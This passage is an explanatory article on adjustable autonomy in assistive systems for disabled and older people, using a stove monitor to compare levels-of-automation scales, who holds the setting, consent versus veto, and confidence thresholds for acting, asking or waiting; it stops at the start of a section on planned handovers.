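# Adjustable autonomy in assistive systems and who sets the level

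## What does it mean to set how far an assistive system may act?

Assistive systems are devices and software that help disabled and older people with everyday activities such as eating, moving about, cooking and taking medicine. Some only carry out commands. Others can do part of the work unprompted. For example, a powered wheelchair can brake before a wall, a feeding robot can choose how to pick up food, and a kitchen sensor can cut the power to a stove. A system has *adjustable autonomy* if a person, or the system itself, can change during use how much the machine does and how much the person decides.

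Assistive systems take many forms. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists servant robots (such as a robot arm on a wheelchair), wearable devices such as exoskeletons and prostheses, and person carriers such as intelligent powered wheelchairs. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024), a review of 87 papers, distinguishes robots that help through physical interaction from social robots, which keep people company or encourage them to exercise. Smart homes and cooking assistants don't need a robot, only a few sensors, a screen or loudspeaker, and a switch. The simplest example to consider is a system of this kind.

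### A stove left on

A person with memory problems lives alone. A kitchen monitor detects that a burner has been on for some time and nobody is in the room. Five settings cover most of what the monitor could do next.

| Setting | What the monitor does | If the resident gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Logs the event and stays silent | The stove stays on |
| Remind | Announces that the stove is on | The stove stays on |
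| Ask before switching off | Offers to switch the stove off and waits for a yes | The stove stays on |
| Switch off unless stopped | Announces that it will switch the stove off shortly, then does so | The stove goes off |
| Switch off and report | Switches the stove off, then tells the resident or a carer | The stove is already off |

"Ask before switching off" is *action by consent*, in which the system acts only after the person agrees. "Switch off unless stopped" is *action unless vetoed*, in which the system announces an action and carries it out if nobody objects in time. The two settings work nearly the same way for a resident who answers promptly. But if the resident has gone to bed or did not understand the voice, the stove stays on under the first setting and goes off under the second. A resident who has forgotten the stove may well not answer, so the most important decision about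 this monitor is probably what it should do when nobody responds.

Products tend to combine several settings in sequence. In *Development of an Assistive Technology for Cognition to Support Meal Preparation*, Pinard, Bottari and colleagues (2022) defined the requirements for a cooking assistant named COOK with three men who had severe traumatic brain injuries (not dementia) and lived in a supported residence in Quebec. If the stove was left unattended, the assistant had to detect this, warn the cook, and turn the stove off if he did not react. The design team rated the shut-off as essential and the warning as only ideal. In *The design and evaluation of new technologies to support people with dementia*, Orpwood modelled the Gloucester smart house on what a carer does. The house prompts the person, intervenes if there is no response, and then reassures them.

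Other designs involve a second person instead of a switch. The cooking guard in *Gerontechnology*, a study of family caregivers of cognitively impaired older adults, allows a set cooking time, such as 45 minutes, and then alerts the older person by screen and voice. If cooking continues for a further set period, the guard sends an alarm to the caregiver. The home monitoring kit in *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden* texts or phones the caregiver when its smoke sensor detects a fire risk at the stove, trying up to six numbers in order. So a full description of a setting has to include the delays and who receives the message.

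### The terms

A *level of automation* is a step on a scale of how much of a task a machine does and how much say a person keeps. One well-known scale has ten steps. The five stove settings form a narrower scale, the *initiative level*, which describes how far a system may go on its own: stay silent, suggest, ask, act unless stopped, or act. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses a similar scale for software agents, called "intervention depth", with three steps: prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or execute without further confirmation.

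A person changes the level of an *adaptable system*, while an *adaptive system* changes its own level based on what it infers about the user or the situation. If the resident's daughter moves the monitor from "remind" to "switch off unless stopped", the monitor is adaptable. If it makes the same change by itself after a week of unanswered reminders, it is adaptive. A monitor that always reminds and then always switches off two minutes later is neither, because somebody fixed the whole sequence in advance. Nanavati and colleagues also found designs in between, in which the user supplies data in a calibration phase, for example by moving an arm through its full range, and the robot adjusts itself to fit.

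A list of permitted actions describes the stove monitor well because the stove is either on or off. It describes movement less well, because a person and a machine can control a movement together. Under *teleoperation*, a person directly controls a robot's movements, which is slow and tiring for someone who has to work a many-jointed arm through a limited input device. Under *shared control*, the system combines the person's commands with the machine's during one task. With some guide robots for blind travellers, for example, the user pushes and the robot steers. *Arbitration* is the rule that combines the two sets of commands, often using a weight between 0 (all person) and 1 (all machine).

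*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes an early example of such a rule. An operator at a laptop could switch two mobile robots between five modes, from dormant to fully autonomous. In the joystick mode, the robot treated the operator's input as a desired direction and weighed it against an estimate of risk. It would not run into an obstacle unless the operator persisted long enough. The robots were meant for remote operators, and their autonomy was adjustable because those operators had to divide their attention. A robot under joystick control worked well until the operator looked away, while a fully autonomous one could run unattended but only wandered and made maps. In assistive use, the person is usually present, and the reasons for changing the level have more to do with ability, fatigue and preference.

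*Sense of agency* is a person's feeling that they are causing and controlling what happens, which can differ from the control they actually have. *Control Without Control* (2026) argues that robots which respond to a user's natural signals may let the user feel in control even without explicit control input. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) compared assistance that reduced the natural variability of people's movements with assistance that preserved it. Participants reported significantly higher agency when it was preserved. However, they were pushing the wheelchair, so the result concerns the helper's sense of agency and doesn't show what an occupant would feel.

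A *default* is the value a setting has until someone changes it. In their literature review, *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home*, James and Clark (2025) report that stove shut-off devices cut the power after 30 minutes on average. If nobody in a household knows how to change that time, it is in effect fixed.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Deciding how much autonomy the stove monitor should have involves at least three questions: how far it may act, who may change that limit, and how certain its estimate of the resident's intentions must be.

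Suppose a resident leaves a stock to simmer for three hours and goes to read in the next room. The sensors can't distinguish this from a forgotten burner, so a monitor set to "switch off and report" would act within its permission and spoil the stock. James and Clark describe similar problems in practice. Limits of 30 minutes caused trouble for slower dishes, and one person with dementia used an egg timer as a reminder to turn the stove back on. In such cases the device needs a way to tell a slow dish from a forgotten one, or failing that a longer limit, rather than more or less permission to act.

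Some scales measure what a system has not been told, regardless of what it is permitted to do. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) defines its levels this way. A reactive robot is told the person's goal and how the person will act, a collaborating robot is told only the goal, and a robot giving unprompted assistance is told neither. A monitor that only reminds the resident about the stove is at the top of this scale, because she never told it what she was cooking or why, but it is one step from the bottom of the scale of initiative. Both rankings are correct, so readers who see "high level" in this literature have to check which scale the writer means.

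A system that is certain about what to do may still lack permission to do it. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, mainly because of surprise and physical risk. A robot that correctly judged that the drawer should be shut would still have startled them. Nanavati and colleagues make the broader point that being able to do something autonomously doesn't mean a robot should. Certainty still affects permission in practice, because designers often let a system act alone only when its confidence is above some threshold. But a person has to choose that threshold, and in doing so decides how much error the resident should put up with.

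The authority to change the limit is a separate matter. In Goodrich and colleagues' system, the robot had some freedom within each mode, but only the operator could switch modes. They add that a design could share this authority too, for example by letting the interface change a robot's mode when the operator's workload leaves a preset range. (They also use the phrase "management by consent", but for automation that ends by itself at a stated limit, not for automation that asks permission to start.) Two kitchens can therefore have identical monitors, both set to "switch off unless stopped" with the same delay, and still differ greatly for their residents if one can change the setting and the other has to ring her son.

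### Who may hold the setting

At least six parties may hold it: the user, a family caregiver, a clinician, care staff, the installer and the manufacturer.

In some systems, users set the level of autonomy themselves. Nanavati and colleagues describe a robotic guide that lets people with visual impairments choose between full and partial autonomy. In dementia care, families often set the level. The caregivers in *Gerontechnology* set the time periods, temperatures and acceptable distance from home that trigger an alarm. According to West Lothian Health and Social Care Partnership's *iGuardstove* page, the iGuardStove shuts the stove off after a chosen time without movement in the kitchen, gives remote access to its settings, and lets family or caregivers disable the stove altogether.

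When an assistive system is part of someone's care, clinicians and staff help decide how far it may act. Gagnon-Roy, Pinard and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Assistive Technology for Cooking for People With Cognitive Impairments*, explain that occupational therapists configure COOK's cognitive support after assessing the user. Caregivers have a separate screen that shows whether the stove is active or has shut down. Pinard and colleagues add that where a severe food allergy makes cooking risky, only an employee of the residence should be able to reactivate the stove after the safety lock has engaged. Control of the appliance is thus divided among several people, and the person who wants to cook may have none.

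Manufacturers and installers help set the level, but they are easy to overlook because they are usually no longer involved when something goes wrong. The manufacturer decides which settings exist. For example, nobody can set a stove timer to give spoken reminders if it cannot produce speech. The installer leaves the timer at a setting that may stay unchanged for years. In *The provision of stove timers to individuals with cognitive impairment*, Nygård, Starkhammar and Lilja (2008) audited 945 case files from a Swedish home-modification agency, most of them for people with diagnosed or suspected dementia or age-related memory problems. They found that the options for tailoring the timer to the person were not used consistently.

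People who hold authority over the setting do not always know that they have it. In Nygård's (2009) focus groups, professionals and home-service aides who dealt with stove timers agreed that the timer was there for safety, but differed on who was responsible for it and even on who its user was. James and Clark report that most family carers valued an alert about a fire, while others did not want to be responsible for their relative's everyday safety and preferred to remain a relative. In TECH@HOME, the person with dementia, the caregiver or both choose the kit's optional functions. Any such arrangement needs a rule for when the two disagree, or when the person's ability to decide has changed since the last choice. Nanavati and colleagues knew of no work that gives guidelines on who should adapt a given robot for a given user.

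### Why one fixed level fits badly

The three men who helped to design COOK lived in the same building, shared a broad diagnosis and were all under the same ban on stoves. One was a former cook who could still plan and make a familiar meal but might forget a burner while he was on social media. Another was deaf and had no sense of smell, so he could not hear a spoken reminder or smell burning food. The third was already cooking in secret, with an electric hotplate and, until staff removed it, a propane camping stove. No single step on the scale suits all three men, and the strictest, no stove at all, had evidently not made the third man safe.

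The right level of autonomy varies by task as well as by person. In Orpwood's example of a night in a smart house, the light fades on as soon as a resident gets out of bed, and a recorded voice explains why. If he wanders for more than ten minutes, the voice suggests that he go back to bed. After fifteen minutes, the system alerts care staff. The system turns on the light before explaining, but only suggests going back to bed. That seems right, and a single level of autonomy for the whole house would be wrong for one of these tasks.

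Preferences also vary, including in ways that a diagnosis does not predict. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said that "the robot should know if the person likes being told or asked". Participants in the robotic-furniture study welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full and during routines such as taking medication, but otherwise wanted the system to wait for a request. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews research on smart assistants for the general public and concludes that people differ in how much initiative they welcome from an assistant and that population-wide design rules do not hold up over long use.

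Dementia progresses, so a level of autonomy that suits a resident now may be wrong months later. Brain Canada's *assistive technology for cognition to increase safety at home*, a description of a project on kitchen support, notes that cooking technology for people with Alzheimer's disease has so far almost always restricted cooking. It proposes a voice-based assistant that can be adapted as a mild impairment advances. But the resident also has to learn each change. James and Clark found that a shut-off device fitted too late could stop people from using the stove at all, because it no longer looked familiar, while one fitted too early could feel like an insult. Some homecare professionals thought it almost impossible for their clients to learn how the device worked, and those clients would benefit from an adjustable system only if someone else adjusted it.

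Nanavati and colleagues found that the level of autonomy users prefer depends on the person and the surroundings. Yet in most of the robotics papers they reviewed, researchers built and tested a single level, usually without explaining why it suited the task or the people. Half of the 87 papers involved no participants with disabilities.

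## Do levels of automation form a single scale?

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control these vehicles remotely, especially how they use manipulator arms and sensors to find and recover objects. Nobody could yet build an undersea robot that worked entirely alone, and breakdowns at depth were expensive, so the practical course was to add some computer help to a remotely operated vehicle and leave the planning to a person. To compare such designs, engineers needed terms for the levels between "manual" and "automated".

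### Ten levels, from choosing to being told

The original table runs to three pages, and most later writers reprint a condensed version. In paraphrase, it goes like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
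| 4 | Recommends one option | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stops the action or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never hear about it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, disregarding the person | Nothing |

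The person chooses the action up to level 4, approves it at level 5, and can only veto it at level 6. From level 7, the person can at best find out afterwards. Three of the stove settings fit this scale: "ask before switching off" is level 5, "switch off unless stopped" is level 6, and "switch off and report" is level 7. "Record only" does not fit any level, because it offers the resident no help, as at level 1, yet the monitor senses and logs the whole time.

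The steps also measure different things. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how many options the person has to look through, and levels 4 to 7 in who makes the final decision. From 7 to 9, the machine does the same thing to the stove, and only the reporting differs. A household could reasonably want a veto before the machine turns the stove off and no message afterwards, but the scale has no step for that combination.

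The scale also assumes a single operator, which is a bigger problem in homes than it was under water. Suppose a monitor switches off the stove and texts the resident's daughter but does not notify the resident. The monitor is at level 7 for the daughter and somewhere above that for the resident.

### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within one system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

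Two stove devices show why this matters. One is a talking reminder that has good sensors but can't turn the stove off. The other is a plain timer that cuts the power after 30 minutes. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 (manual) to 10 (automatic).

| Function | Talking reminder | Plain timer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9: sensors track heat and movement | 1: a clock starts when the stove does |
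| Analysing it | 8: works out that the stove is on and the kitchen is empty | 1: none |
| Choosing an action | 2: announces that the stove is on, and the resident decides what to do | 9: always cuts the power at 30 minutes |
| Carrying it out | 1: the resident turns the knob | 9: the timer cuts the power |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Both devices are "medium" on average, but they behave differently. If the resident leaves a pan of hot oil after five minutes, the reminder plays, but the timer does nothing for another 25. If she stands at the stove stirring a risotto for 40 minutes, the reminder stays silent, but the timer turns the stove off before she finishes. If she falls asleep in the next room, the reminder goes unheard and the stove stays on, whereas the timer eventually turns it off.

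One design is clearly more automated than another only if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked, including the reminder and the timer. To rank those two, somebody has to decide which functions count most. The timer scores higher, by 29 points to 21, if carrying out the action counts double, while the reminder leads by the same margin if gathering information does. The five stove settings form a single scale only because they all describe one monitor with the same sensors and switch.

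Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Their main test was the effect on the people using the system, since automation changes what people do and can add the work of coordinating with it. They also considered how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. With the two stove devices, a false alarm from the reminder annoys the resident for a few seconds, while a mistimed cut-off ruins her meal. The reminder can therefore be wrong more often before she is worse off for having it.

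Level names in recent assistive systems still don't make clear which function they refer to. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a robot for daily activities that users control with their eyes and with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At the two lower levels, users select objects with their eyes and issue commands by EEG. These levels differ mainly in navigation. Users steer the robot themselves at the low level, and at the middle level they pick a landmark and the robot drives there. At the top level, users communicate only an overall intention, such as a choice of drink, and the robot does the rest. The first step up therefore automates mainly driving, and the next automates almost everything else at once. No level lets users steer the robot themselves but have it fetch the cup on its own.

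Writers on clinical robots have noticed the same problem. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting autonomy along four linked dimensions, which differ from the four functions proposed in 2000. Three are the robot's abilities, the advice its software can give, and how far the work can proceed without continuous input. The fourth is human authority, which covers who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. Human authority is a useful addition when describing a care device's settings, because different people can have authority over two devices that score the same on all four of the earlier functions.

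### Scales for robots

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) made a ten-point scale specifically for robots. According to the summary in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a robot's level depends on its ability to sense, plan and act, and designers should consider the task's complexity and risk when choosing a level.

Robinson et al. (2023), in *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration*, scored the robots in a survey of published research on ten levels that match this scale. Three levels came up often. At level 2, teleoperation, the robot helps with the action but a person does the sensing and planning. At level 6, "shared control with human initiative", the robot senses, plans and acts while a person monitors its progress. At level 10, it does everything without human intervention. The lower part of the scale thus tracks which functions the robot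 has taken over. By level 6 it has taken over all three, and what remains to distinguish it from level 10 is whether somebody is watching. (This is also a looser use of "shared control" than the one in the previous section, where the person's and the machine's commands combine during the task.)

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, still sorts them along a single scale, from teleoperation through semi-autonomy to full autonomy. Its examples of teleoperation include systems in which a language model turns an operator's general command into detailed robot actions, and one in which an experimenter approves each generated reply before the robot speaks. The term "teleoperation" thus covers both approving a proposed reply, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and steering every movement by joystick, which is level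 1.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) tries to fix this for software by separating autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as how far a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Being able to change the environment with tools counts as agency. (This is unrelated to a user's sense of agency.) For example, fitting a power switch to the talking reminder gives it more agency, and requiring it to ask before using the switch limits its autonomy. A settings menu usually controls only autonomy, because the device's abilities were fixed when it was bought.

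### Involvement before and during operation

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers that mention autonomy. Only 235 of them stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Another 238 used the word only as a label. This looseness has led to conflicting findings, with greater autonomy increasing trust in one study and reducing it in another. Kim and colleagues suspect that one study measured how little people intervened and the other how clever the robot seemed.

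They distinguish six forms of autonomy. Three concern what happens while the robot is running. *Operational autonomy* is the degree to which no human operator is involved, *intentional autonomy* is the degree to which the robot pursues a goal, and *shared autonomy* requires both the person and the robot to act purposefully. *Cognitive autonomy* and *physical autonomy* describe how much the robot reasons and how freely it moves. *Non-deterministic autonomy* is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before it started.

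In this taxonomy, a robot can be more involved without the person being less involved. Both are highly involved when a drone swarm actively pursues goals and its operator stays busy, while a robot that wanders at random has no goal and no operator.

The distinction between specifying behaviour in advance and supervising it later is especially useful for assistive devices. The plain stove timer has full operational autonomy, since nobody operates it while it runs, but almost no non-deterministic autonomy, since somebody decided in advance everything it will do. How much control the resident has over it depends mostly on whether she made those decisions. Kim and colleagues considered measures of non-deterministic autonomy such as counting the conditions in a robot's program or the variety of environments it might meet, but concluded that it remains unclear how to measure it.

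Yang and colleagues tested how people feel about the distinction by describing four versions of the same household robot: one that the manufacturer programmed, one that the user taught, one that a third-party professional operated remotely, and one that the user operated remotely. The 21 respondents rated their expected sense of agency on a five-point scale. They were a convenience sample of people aged 18 to 34 at an American university and were not recruited for having a disability.

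In the statistical model, autonomous action lowered the rating by 0.865 points and third-party involvement lowered it by 1.996. When both were present, the total drop was 0.980 points smaller than the sum of the two. The robot that the user taught therefore scores about 0.9 points below the one the user operates, the manufacturer's robot about 1.9 below, and the professionally operated robot about 2.0 below. Respondents rated the robot they had taught closer to the one they drove themselves than to the manufacturer's robot, although a scale of human involvement during operation would put the two autonomous robots together.

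The description of the user-taught robot said that users could take over with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied, but the description of the manufacturer's robot did not. Some of the difference may therefore come from being able to intervene rather than from having taught the robot. Respondents were also only imagining these robots, and living with a robot one has taught badly may feel less like control.

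### Does the level predict how people will perform?

A scale would be more useful to designers if it predicted the effects of automation. More automation is usually expected to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but leave people less aware of what is going on and less able to take over when the automation fails. In a March 2018 journal special issue, David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioned how well existing models of levels support such predictions, though he wanted to refine the models rather than abandon them. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the special issue for engineers.

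In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning went further than Kaber and proposed that researchers consider abandoning levels. They re-examined a meta-analysis of 18 studies that had found the expected pattern. Only four of the studies included anyone other than students. They reported how closely the ranking of automation levels matched the ranking of results in these four studies and in their own unpublished experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings).

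More automation went with better routine performance on the main task for airline pilots (the value was 1) and worse performance for military personnel working outside their expertise (−0.816). There was no detectable difference for air traffic controllers, active-duty military personnel in a futuristic simulation, or the nuclear operators (0 for each group). The nuclear operators were more aware of the situation at higher levels of automation, although Yang and colleagues note that research in other fields has generally found the opposite.

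These numbers are weaker evidence against levels than they look. The method ranks two results differently only if the difference is statistically significant, so a small study that misses a real effect scores 0. Professional operators are hard to recruit, and studies of them tend to be small. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. But anyone who wants to use levels for prediction has to produce evidence that they predict results, and five inconsistent studies are weak evidence of that.

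They concede that levels might predict performance in simple settings. The evidence about simple settings comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks after a few hours' training. A resident with memory problems who receives a new stove monitor and no training is in a very different situation, even if a kitchen with one monitor sounds simple.

Several airlines began with policies that defined strict levels of automation for pilots. After some experience, they concluded that no such linear hierarchy existed, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Like pilots, a family can adjust each automated device in a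 home separately, turning a stove monitor, a pill dispenser or a door sensor up or down.

Splitting the scale into several doesn't fully answer the objection. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that with enough separate hierarchies, researchers end up describing each system individually and can no longer make general predictions. This is a serious problem for a scientist studying how automation affects people in general, but much less of one for a designer writing the settings for a single product, who mostly needs to describe that product accurately.

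### Dividing the work, or doing it together

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to the idea of dividing the work between person and machine. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (managing without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient in that it can clean a room without help, whereas the Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. More fundamentally, they argue that designers should attend to interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other to do the job. A level of automation describes which of them does a task but omits this interdependence.

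When a monitor takes over switching off the stove, the resident still needs to know that the power went off, why it did, and how to get it back. The monitor also needs a way to detect that she has returned. A designer who merely moves "carrying it out" from the person's column to the machine's could miss these needs and leave the resident pressing a switch that doesn't work.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also rejects a single scale, but he disagrees with Johnson and colleagues that computers are teammates or "co-active partners". In his view, people should remain responsible for what they do with computers. He proposes two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should usually aim high on both. For instance, users of cameras, home appliances and powered wheelchairs appreciate the automation but still see themselves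 as operating the device.

High automation with little human control suits airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene. Activities that people want to master for their own sake call for high human control and little automation, and Shneiderman's examples include playing the piano and baking. For someone who loves to cook, the best assistance may be less than the technology allows, even if more help would produce a better dinner. Shneiderman also accepts that people can have too much control, and he approves of the interlock that prevents them from opening a self-cleaning oven above 600°F (about 315°C).

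Shneiderman's case rests on examples rather than tests, and it is weakest for a single decision at a single moment. If the stove is on and the resident doesn't answer, either the power goes off without her agreement or it stays on. No design can let both her and the machine make that final decision. But most of her control comes from other decisions. She can choose the time limit beforehand, exempt the slow cooker, cancel a shut-off during the countdown, and turn the power back on herself. High automation and high control can coexist because they apply to different decisions, many of them made before the machine acts. This is easier to see with Kim and colleagues' taxonomy than with Shneiderman's two axes.

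### What Sheridan and Wickens answered

Sheridan argues that critics have expected too much of the scale. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank proposed it to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended it as guidance for design. He had already remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", a passage Shneiderman quotes.

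This answer is fair for the 1978 scale, but it doesn't cover the later four-function model. Sheridan and his co-authors offered that model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", so objections about poor guidance apply to it directly.

*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the later model, arguing that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns about using the trade-off model in design by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others. The trade-off is at least worth checking in a home. A resident whose stove has switched itself off for a year may have stopped looking at it, which would leave her worse off than before if the sensor failed. That is a reason to test the particular device with the people who will use it, since evidence from airline pilots and nuclear operators gives little indication of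 what the test would show.

### What a scale can do for a settings menu

For one action on one device, a scale is a good checklist. Someone designing the stove monitor's menu can go down the ten levels and might notice that the product offers a reminder and an automatic shut-off but nothing in between. A resident who would accept a shut-off with a chance to stop it then has to choose between too little help and too much. At the levels around 5 and 6, the designer also has to specify what happens if nobody answers, which a label such as "balanced mode" leaves open. The four functions instead show whether two settings differ only in what the device may do, or also in what it senses and how it interprets the result.

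Designers can't work out from a scale alone which level to recommend, because that depends on the person, the consequences of mistakes and the reliability of the sensors. A scale also doesn't justify using one slider for a whole house. Even on a single device, a slider marked "autonomy" is hard to use without knowing what each position does. For example, a resident whose stove monitor is set to "ask before switching off" might get tired of being interrupted. Moving the slider down to "record only" would stop the questions, but the monitor would no longer switch off a stove she had left on. Moving it up to "switch off and report" would also stop the questions, because the monitor would switch the stove off without waiting for her answer.

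## How does a setting decide whether the system acts, asks or waits?

A setting such as "ask before switching off" only works if the software has a rule for deciding from sensor readings whether to act, ask or wait. Designers can write a permission for each action, have the system compare its confidence with two thresholds, plan a sequence of handovers between person and machine, or, for movement, blend the person's commands with the machine's. Turning the help up or down has different effects under these rules, and sometimes the effect isn't what the control's label suggests.

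### A permission for each action

The simplest rule sets a permission for each action the system can take. A household might let the stove monitor text the resident's daughter at any time, switch the stove off unless the resident objects, and switch it back on only after the resident agrees. The monitor needs only a trigger, such as a hot burner and an empty kitchen, and doesn't have to estimate what the resident wants.

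Asking for consent before acting and acting unless vetoed both have drawbacks, even when communication goes well. In a short review, *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025) explain that asking for consent keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. Acting unless vetoed requires less, but users may feel that the robot is taking over.

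The difference between consent and veto grows when the resident does not answer every alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor raises 100 alerts, 90 for forgotten burners and 10 for pots she is simmering on purpose, and that she answers half of each kind in time, always correctly. Requiring her consent to turn off a burner would leave 45 forgotten burners on, while turning it off unless she vetoes would let 5 simmering pots go cold. In practice, a resident who has fallen asleep is less likely to answer than one who is waiting for her stock, so consent would probably leave even more forgotten burners on, and veto would spoil fewer meals.

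When a system acts unless the user vetoes the action, the time limit determines how much chance the user has to do so. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants used in an office by a group of researchers, not by disabled or older people. The researchers took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. If a pending reply is equally likely to arrive in every minute, as the paper's model assumes, 63% of replies would arrive within a five-minute limit at the workstation but only 8% on the handheld. Receiving 90% of replies would take about 12 minutes at the workstation and well over two hours on the handheld.

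The same five-minute veto therefore gives people a fair chance to object in some places, but in others it does little more than announce what the system will do. A resident who speaks slowly, or who needs several minutes to reach a button, might not get a fair chance to object in her own kitchen. A longer limit would help her, but it would also leave a forgotten burner on for longer.

When the setting requires consent, a time limit only ends the monitor's offer to act. The designer still has to decide whether the monitor should ask again, ask someone else or stop asking.

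### Two thresholds on confidence

A permission rule treats a pan of smoking oil and a pot of stock alike if both set off the same trigger. The monitor could instead estimate the probability *p* that the resident wants the stove off, then act when *p* is high, ask when it is moderate and wait when it is low.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) explains how to choose the two dividing lines between waiting, asking and acting. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that examines an email when the user opens it and can offer to schedule a meeting. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimates the probability that the user wants this help. LookOut then compares the *expected utility* of each option, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

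The stove example illustrates the method with invented numbers. Switching the stove off is worth 10 if the resident wants it off and −20 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking always leads to the right outcome, but it interrupts her, which subtracts *c* from the value of that outcome.

- Waiting is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 10*p* − *c*. If she wants the stove off, she says yes and gains 10. If not, she says no and nothing happens. She bears the interruption either way.
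- Acting is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 30*p* − 20.

Asking is better than waiting when 10*p* − *c* > 0, which means *p* > *c*/10. Acting is better than asking when 30*p* − 20 > 10*p* − *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/20. The table gives the result for three values of *c*.

| Cost of a question | Monitor waits | Monitor asks | Monitor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *p* below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
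| 5 | *p* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 7 | *p* below 0.67 | never | above 0.67 |

Suppose a resident who is tired of questions chooses "ask me less" in the settings menu, which raises *c* from 2 to 5. In some cases the monitor now does nothing instead of asking, as the resident probably expects. But the resident has also permitted it to switch the stove off without asking when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, asking used to be worth 6 and acting 4. Asking is now worth only 3, so the monitor acts. If the estimate is accurate, one in five switch-offs at *p* = 0.8 will be unwanted.

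To avoid this, the menu needs to separate the two thresholds. LookOut lets users set each one directly, so someone could raise the lower threshold to 0.5 and leave the upper one at 0.9. Users can also enter values for the outcomes, but getting the same result that way is harder. The upper threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*, where *L* is the loss from an unwanted action. With *c* at 5, the resident would have to raise *L* from 20 to 50 to keep the threshold at 0.9, which few people would work out by trial and error.

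The sums also hold only if she answers. If she answers only half the questions, and silence means no action, asking is worth 5*p* − *c*. With *c* at 2, the range of *p* in which the monitor asks shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to 0.4–0.72. The monitor would therefore more often act without asking when a resident has trouble answering. That may be sensible if she is usually asleep, but if she needs longer to speak, it would be better to give her the time.

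LookOut treats silence as a refusal. It waits for a period that depends on *p*, stays longer if it detects "hmmm" or "uh", and then apologises and disappears. However, its utility calculation has no separate outcome for a missing reply. Scerri and colleagues criticise this omission because their assistants worked in an office where people often didn't reply in time and others were waiting for the result.

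Thresholds can also change without anyone changing the settings. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and less bad on a larger screen, where it hides less. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. A stove monitor that accounted for such factors could ask at 0.8 one day and act at 0.8 the next, and both could be correct given the utilities.

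All of this depends on *p* being accurate. If the monitor puts *p* at 95% in cases where it is right only 70% of the time, it will act when it should have asked. Horvitz describes a working prototype and gives some data on when users were ready for an offer of help, but he doesn't report a trial of how well people chose their own thresholds.

### A planned sequence of handovers

After asking, a system can wait, do something to buy time, ask again, and finally act. Scerri and colleagues adopted this approach after simpler rules had gone badly wrong in Electric Elves, the system of office assistants they built and used at the University of Southern California.

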